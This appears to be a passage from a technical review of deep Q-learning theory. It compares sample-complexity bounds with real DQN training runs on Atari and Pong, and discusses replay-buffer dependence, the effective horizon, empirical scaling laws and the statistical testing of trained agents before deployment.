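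Part of this growth comes from Qi assuming only that the reward, the drift and the noise have limited slope in the action. If the next state is x + aΔt plus noise, the expected next value depends on a as smoothly as it does on x, and only the reward can be less smooth. The factor Δt in the second term also seems avoidable when the action doesn't affect the noise, as in Qi's tracking example. Holding a different action for a time Δt then changes the value by at most a constant times Δt, so the slope in the action shrinks along with the permitted error. The second term would be of order ε^(−dₐ), which is still exponential in the number of motors. For six motors with constants set to 1, it would be 64 instead of 64 million.

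The theorem shows that a network of this size exists when the environment's dynamics are known. It doesn't bound the number of transitions or gradient steps needed to find that network. Qi presents the theorem as a theory of the Bellman targets, not a convergence theorem for DQN.

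## Comparing a bound with a real training run

Atari games have up to 18 actions, and DQN agents usually learn them with a discount of 0.99 and with rewards clipped to lie between −1 and 1. In this section, we use these numbers instead of those in the running example. They give a horizon of 100 and a Q\* between −100 and 100. We set the target error to 1, which is 1% of the largest possible value.

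### Atari numbers in the exact-fit bound

The theorem of Zhang and colleagues assumes that some network equals Q\* exactly. With C and the hidden constant set to 1, it bounds the sup-norm error by

18 / (0.01² × √N) = 180,000/√N,

which falls to 1 at N = 3.2 × 10¹⁰ transitions. The standard Atari run has 50 million transitions (200 million frames), about 650 times fewer. At 60 frames per second, the run amounts to 39 days of play and the bound to 68 years.

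The shortfall is larger if N means the size of the replay buffer, as it does in the algorithm. With DQN's buffer of a million transitions, the bound on the error is 180, but a network that outputs zero everywhere is never wrong by more than 100. The theorem's separate condition on the buffer is even harder to meet, because it grows with K³T, where K is the number of units per layer and T is the number of target updates. With 512 units and the 2,400 target updates that the theorem requires here, K³T alone is about 3 × 10¹¹.

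The bound's number of target updates is much closer to practice, since the standard run has about 5,000. But the run has too little data for each round, because it collects only 10,000 new transitions between target updates.

Agents learn to play many Atari games well within 50 million transitions, so 3.2 × 10¹⁰ transitions can't be necessary for good play. This is consistent with the theorem, because its bound is sufficient for even the hardest problem that meets its assumptions, and a particular game can be far easier.

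But trained agents may not reach a sup-norm error of 1 after 50 million transitions. Nobody can compute Q\* for a full Atari game to check, and an agent can play well with inaccurate estimates as long as it ranks the actions correctly. Even 3.2 × 10¹⁰ transitions may not be enough, because the bound's constants are unknown, its proof has gaps, and it requires training to start near the right weights.

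### The Pong test

Zhang and colleagues tested the 1/√N rate on Pong, with buffers of 400 to 2,500 transitions. They averaged ten training runs for each buffer size and measured how far the test score fell short of the maximum of 21 points. The shortfall was nearly linear in 1/√N, and the results varied less between runs with larger buffers.

With Pong's six actions and a discount of 0.99, the bound is 1,200 even for the largest buffer. This is far above any possible error, so the test can only check the trend.

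The range is also too narrow to identify the rate. Between 400 and 2,500 transitions, 1/√N falls only from 0.05 to 0.02. At evenly spaced values of 1/√N in this range, 1/N and N^(−1/4) both have a correlation above 0.99 with 1/√N, so a shortfall that followed either one would also look nearly linear in 1/√N.

Another explanation for the improvement is that a larger buffer gave each minibatch a more varied sample of the game, even if the agent collected no more data overall. Training lasted up to 200 games, or about 400,000 steps, so a game took about 2,000 steps. The smallest buffer held a fifth of a game and the largest slightly more than one. Zhang and colleagues justify their assumption of independent data by noting that buffers in practice hold millions of transitions, but that justification doesn't apply to the much smaller buffers in their test.

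The score is a poor substitute for the sup-norm error. As shown earlier, adding the same constant to every output changes the error but not the score, and even a small error can allow a large loss of reward. The score also counts every point equally, while the discounted sum gives a point 100 steps away only 37% of the weight of an immediate one. The experiment is evidence that larger buffers helped in Pong, but it doesn't test the sup-norm bound.

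### How dependent the data are

Halgryn and colleagues measured the dependence between transitions in three standard test problems: CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart), FrozenLake (crossing a grid with holes) and LunarLander. Their estimator measures how strongly a state-action pair depends on the pair k places earlier in a sequence. For each pair, it finds the 20 most similar pairs in the sequence and records the outcome k places after each one. It then computes the distance between the distribution of these 20 outcomes and the distribution of all outcomes. The estimate is the largest such distance, minus the value that random shuffling produces.

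They first applied this to the trajectories of trained agents. In all three problems, the dependence was clear at short distances and faded at longer ones. In FrozenLake and LunarLander it faded roughly exponentially, as their theorem assumes, but in CartPole it faded much more slowly. They then examined the minibatches used in training, where some dependence remained but faded roughly exponentially with position in the minibatch.

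This supports Halgryn and colleagues' objection to treating the data as independent. It supports exponential mixing less strongly, because the estimate tends to shrink with k by construction. A minibatch has 128 transitions, so at k = 88 only 40 pairs have a successor k places later, and the 20 neighbors are half of them. At k = 107 only the neighbors are left, and the estimate is exactly zero. The estimator also conditions on a single earlier pair instead of the whole past, so it can miss dependence, which is why they call it a proxy. They ran each experiment once and didn't vary the settings.

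The minibatches also came from the paper's own sampler, which joins blocks of consecutive transitions with gaps between them. The paper gives the two lengths as 2 and 42 but is inconsistent about which is the block and which is the gap. If the blocks are longer, as the proposition about the sampler requires, a minibatch is a nearly unbroken stretch of 134 transitions. The sampler would then explain little of why dependence faded faster in CartPole minibatches than in trajectories. A more likely reason would be that agents still in training drop the pole often, so one minibatch spans several short episodes.

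DQN's usual sampler draws uniformly from the whole buffer. If 128 draws from a million transitions are sorted by time, neighboring draws are about 7,800 transitions apart on average. Independence is therefore probably a better approximation with that sampler than in these experiments, at least within one minibatch. The approximation is much worse across rounds, because only 1% of the buffer is new at each target update in the standard Atari run, whereas the theorems that require new data in every round assume 100%.

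### Testing the other assumptions

The best direct evidence comes from problems small enough to solve exactly. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*, used eight of them, including gridworlds, a pendulum and a random graph. They ran fitted Q-iteration with ReLU networks and replaced parts of the algorithm with exact calculations to study one source of error at a time. They measured both the reward and the distance from Q\* in sup norm.

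To examine exact fit, they removed all sampling error and compared the network that fitted Q-iteration produced with the network of the same size that fits Q\* best in mean square. For small networks, the first was often much further from Q\*. Small networks could therefore represent a better approximation than the algorithm found, which can happen when Bellman completeness fails. With large networks, approximation error was no longer a major problem. Small networks also earned less reward, so in this comparison lower reward did accompany larger sup-norm error.

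Larger networks also did better in a later study of simulated robots. Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, measured the squared gap between the network's output and its target on transitions held out of training. This gap fell steadily as the network grew. For small networks, larger minibatches reduced the gap on the training data but increased it on the held-out data. To find the cause, they trained a second network on the same targets without letting it influence the first. When a small network produced the targets, the second network had a high held-out error whatever its own size. Poor targets were therefore the main problem, and fitting a larger network to them helped only partly.

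Most theorems for smooth functions assume that training finds the best-fitting network in every round. In practice, training rarely fits the targets fully because they keep changing, according to the 2025 study. A perfect fit would not always help either, since too many gradient steps caused overfitting in the 2019 experiments, and using the known solution to decide when to stop early improved the results. The theorems avoid overfitting by limiting the size of the network according to the amount of data, but people who train agents usually choose a network without such a rule.

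Fitting can also become harder as training goes on. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues, 2025) discusses plasticity loss, in which a network becomes less able to fit new targets after many updates. Late errors affect the final result more than early errors of the same size, because they shrink less before training ends.

The 2019 results on coverage agree with the theory. Data spread broadly over states and actions generally gave better performance, and data from the agent's current policy weren't always best. However, these environments were small enough to cover completely, which is impossible for Atari.

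The assumption of a fixed behavior policy may matter less than expected. Fu and colleagues found in 2019 that neither changes in the data distribution nor moving targets were associated with worse performance. With a large buffer, the data also change little between target updates. But the theorems require the coverage condition to hold for the whole run, and an agent whose policy changes may stop visiting states it still needs to evaluate. Halgryn and colleagues list this drift as an open problem for their analysis.

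Outright divergence occurred in only 0.9% of the 2019 experiments. The same paper cites a 2018 study by van Hasselt and colleagues, in which the estimates of DQN variants on Atari seldom grew without limit. The known examples of divergence are therefore poor predictors of what usually happens, though estimates that stay bounded can still be wrong.

### Predicting speed from the environment

An agent choosing among A actions at each of T steps may have to try nearly all Aᵀ sequences in the worst case. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, looked for a property that explains why many problems are easier. They computed complete tables of states, transitions and rewards for 155 deterministic environments: 67 Atari problems, 55 levels from the Procgen games and 33 gridworlds. Some have tens of millions of states,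 and most of the environments were cut short to keep the tables manageable.

In about two-thirds of these environments, an agent could act optimally by choosing the action that would give the highest expected reward if all later actions were random. PPO, an algorithm that trains a policy directly, solved 80 of the 104 environments with this property and 15 of the 51 without it.

The effective horizon generalizes this property. Consider an algorithm that tries every sequence of k actions, follows each with random actions until the end of the episode, and repeats this m times. It then commits to the first action of the best sequence and moves on to the next step. Over T steps this takes

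T² × Aᵏ × m = T² × Aᴴ, with H = k + log m / log A,

where H is the effective horizon if k and m are the cheapest values that find an optimal policy with probability at least one half. If only one sequence earns any reward, H is about T. If every correct action earns a reward at once, a few random continuations are enough and H barely grows with T. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, with three actions, H is at most 10.2. The bound is then about 1.8 × 10⁸ steps, compared with 10²⁵ in the worst case. DQN needed fewer than 1.5 million.

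Laidlaw and colleagues trained DQN for five million steps in every environment, and it found an optimal policy in 117 of them. The table compares DQN's results with five bounds. The first two columns cover only the environments that DQN solved, and the last shows how accurately each bound predicted which environments DQN would solve.

| Bound | Rank correlation with DQN's steps | Median factor between bound and DQN | Accuracy |
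| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worst case, about Aᵀ sequences | 0.15 | 5.5 × 10¹⁰ | 76% |
| Time for random actions to visit every pair | 0.27 | 3.9 × 10⁶ | 85% |
| States × actions × T | 0.31 | 31 | 77% |
| Exhaustive planning over a shorter window | 0.58 | 80,000 | 85% |
| Effective horizon | 0.74 | 67 | 86% |

The effective horizon ranks the environments best, but the bound based on the number of states is typically closer to the real number of steps, even though it ranks the environments badly. The effective horizon is barely better than two of the other bounds at predicting success, and always predicting success would be right 75% of the time. Running PPO and using its number of steps as the prediction gives a correlation of 0.77 and a median error of only a factor of 2.3.

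To test whether the bounds also predict the effect of a change, Laidlaw and colleagues added intermediate rewards to the gridworlds, making 77 new versions, and compared the predicted change in learning time with the actual one. For DQN, the correlation was 0.35 for the effective horizon and 0.70 for the shorter planning window. Bounds that ignore rewards predict no change, yet they were typically off by a factor of only 1.9, compared with 12 for the effective horizon.

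The theory of the effective horizon H covers only deterministic environments and leaves out generalization between similar states, which is the reason for using a network. Computing H requires the full table, which is more information than the agent needs to solve the problem. The theory concerns finding an optimal policy and gives no guarantee about the error in Q.

### Predicting speed from smaller runs

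Another approach is to measure learning speed in cheap runs and extrapolate. Rybkin and colleagues did this for value-based methods on 12 simulated control tasks. Let σ be the replay ratio, the number of gradient steps per transition. They found that the number of transitions needed to reach a chosen reward is close to

D(σ) = D_min + (b/σ)ᵃ,

with constants D_min, a and b fitted to the data. Suppose D_min is 100,000, a is 1/2 and the second term is 300,000 at σ = 1. Raising σ to 4 reduces the second term to 150,000, so the total falls from 400,000 transitions to 250,000. The number of gradient steps rises from 400,000 to a million.

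D_min is the closest counterpart to a sample-complexity bound, because it estimates how much data the agent would need with unlimited computation. But making σ very large would not measure it, because very high replay ratios cause overfitting and plasticity loss. To counter these, Rybkin and colleagues reduce the minibatch size and learning rate as σ rises, again following fitted power laws. Their predictions held up well on replay ratios and budgets left out of the fit.

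Fu and colleagues added the size of the network to this law in 2025:

D(σ, P) = D_min + (b/σ)ᵃ + (c/P)ᵉ,

where P is the number of weights, and c and e are further constants. Averaged over four tasks, the predicted number of transitions was off by 10.0% on the settings used for the fit, 14.9% on settings between them and 18.0% on settings beyond them. This is far more accurate than any bound in this field. The law also recommends how to divide extra computation. Compared with its recommendation, increasing only the replay ratio took 26% more data on average, and increasing only the network took 11% more.

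The last term falls as the network grows, so larger networks need less data. Under the buffer condition of Zhang and colleagues, the data requirement instead grows with the cube of the number of units per layer. A correct theorem can still have this trend if its proof adds to the bound for every extra weight but doesn't account for larger networks being easier to train or producing better targets.

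No one has yet derived these laws from theory. Their constants depend on the task, the algorithm and the chosen reward, so the laws can't predict how fast an agent will learn a new task without trial runs on it. Both studies used robot-control problems with continuous actions, where a second network chooses the actions, so the numbers don't transfer to DQN on Atari.

Reward is also hard to extrapolate, because it can stay flat for a long time and then jump. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, studied this in two games with randomly generated levels. They trained agents with an actor-critic method, which learns a policy alongside a value function, so their results aren't direct evidence about Q-learning. The average reward didn't extrapolate well to larger runs, but Elo ratings, which are used in chess, did. To compute the ratings,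 they treated each test level as a match won by the agent with the higher reward. The best rating rose by about 241 points in one game and 224 in the other for each tenfold increase in computation. On the usual Elo scale, an agent with ten times the computation would win about 80% of the matches.

The trend held for runs with up to 100 times as much computation as those used for the fit. But in the second game the best network size didn't grow steadily with computation, and Zheng and colleagues argue that scaling laws need not exist for every environment. Small runs can also be a poor guide to which algorithm to choose. In large experiments, Korkmaz (2026) found that the ranking of algorithms at one data budget doesn't hold at another (*Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*).

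### Trends that a bound can guide

The number of target updates is one of the few quantities for which theory gives a useful minimum. Even exact updates can take 459 rounds to reduce the error from 100 to 1, so in a run of 50 million actions, the interval between target updates should not exceed about 109,000 actions. The usual interval of 10,000 actions gives 5,000 updates, which is well above the minimum and allows for inexact updates. Within this limit, the tabular analysis supports using short intervals early in training and longer ones later.

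Theory suggests that more data in the replay buffer help, but with diminishing returns. Experiments only partly support this. According to St-Arnaud and colleagues, *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* found that a larger buffer greatly improved performance in some tasks and had no effect in others. It also recommends keeping the oldest policy in the buffer recent. At a fixed replay ratio, enlarging the buffer conflicts with this advice because a larger buffer keeps older data.

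The discount factor γ has the strongest effect on the bounds. In the exact-fit theorem, lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.95 reduces the required data by a factor of 625 for the same absolute error, or 25 for the same error relative to the largest value. The reduction may be smaller in a real training run, but some reduction is plausible because the agent has less of the future to estimate. However, the agent then optimizes a different objective, in which a reward 100 steps away has a weight of 0.6% instead of 37%. It makes sense to try a lower γ first and raise it if the agent neglects distant rewards.

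Theory also supports exploring widely at first and less later. In the Pong experiments of Zhang and colleagues, agents that never explored improved fastest at the start but had the worst and least stable final scores. A declining schedule did better than a fixed exploration probability of 0.1, which led to slower progress. Zhang and colleagues count this slower progress as support for their theorem, although in the theorem less exploration speeds up convergence. The experiments therefore support a declining schedule better than the theorem's formula does.

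Some trends in the bounds are poor predictors of real training runs. For example, the amount of data required grows with the size of the network and, in some theorems, rises steeply with the number of actions. The bounds also give no reason to limit the number of gradient steps per transition, although too many can cause overfitting.

### Budgets and guarantees for deployment

A bound shouldn't be used to set a training budget. The Atari calculation is too high by a factor of at least several hundred for ordinary play, and no fixed correction would work because the discrepancy varies from problem to problem. In half of the environments of Laidlaw and colleagues that DQN solved, even the best-ranked bound was off by more than a factor of 67. It is better to train several small agents on the actual task, fit a curve like that of Rybkin and colleagues, and test its prediction on a somewhat larger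 run before relying on it.

A bound is even less suited to certifying a deployed system. The user would need to know the hidden constants and verify assumptions that are mostly easier to refute than to confirm. Steier advises checking a theorem's assumptions before applying it and estimating how well the data cover the states that the new policy will visit. If coverage is poor, he recommends holding back deployment and collecting more data. These checks can show that a guarantee doesn't apply, but passing them doesn't establish a sup-norm bound, because they can miss the same error spikes that the training data miss.

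Testing the finished agent directly gives a more modest guarantee that holds for any network and training method. Suppose we run the agent in 1,000 independent test episodes and its total reward in each lies between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average over these episodes is within 0.043 of the agent's true expected reward in deployment with 95% confidence, as long as the test episodes come from the same distribution as those in deployment. This guarantee doesn't limit the harm in rare situations. If a dangerous state occurs once in 10,000 episodes, a test of 1,000 episodes will miss it about 90% of the time.
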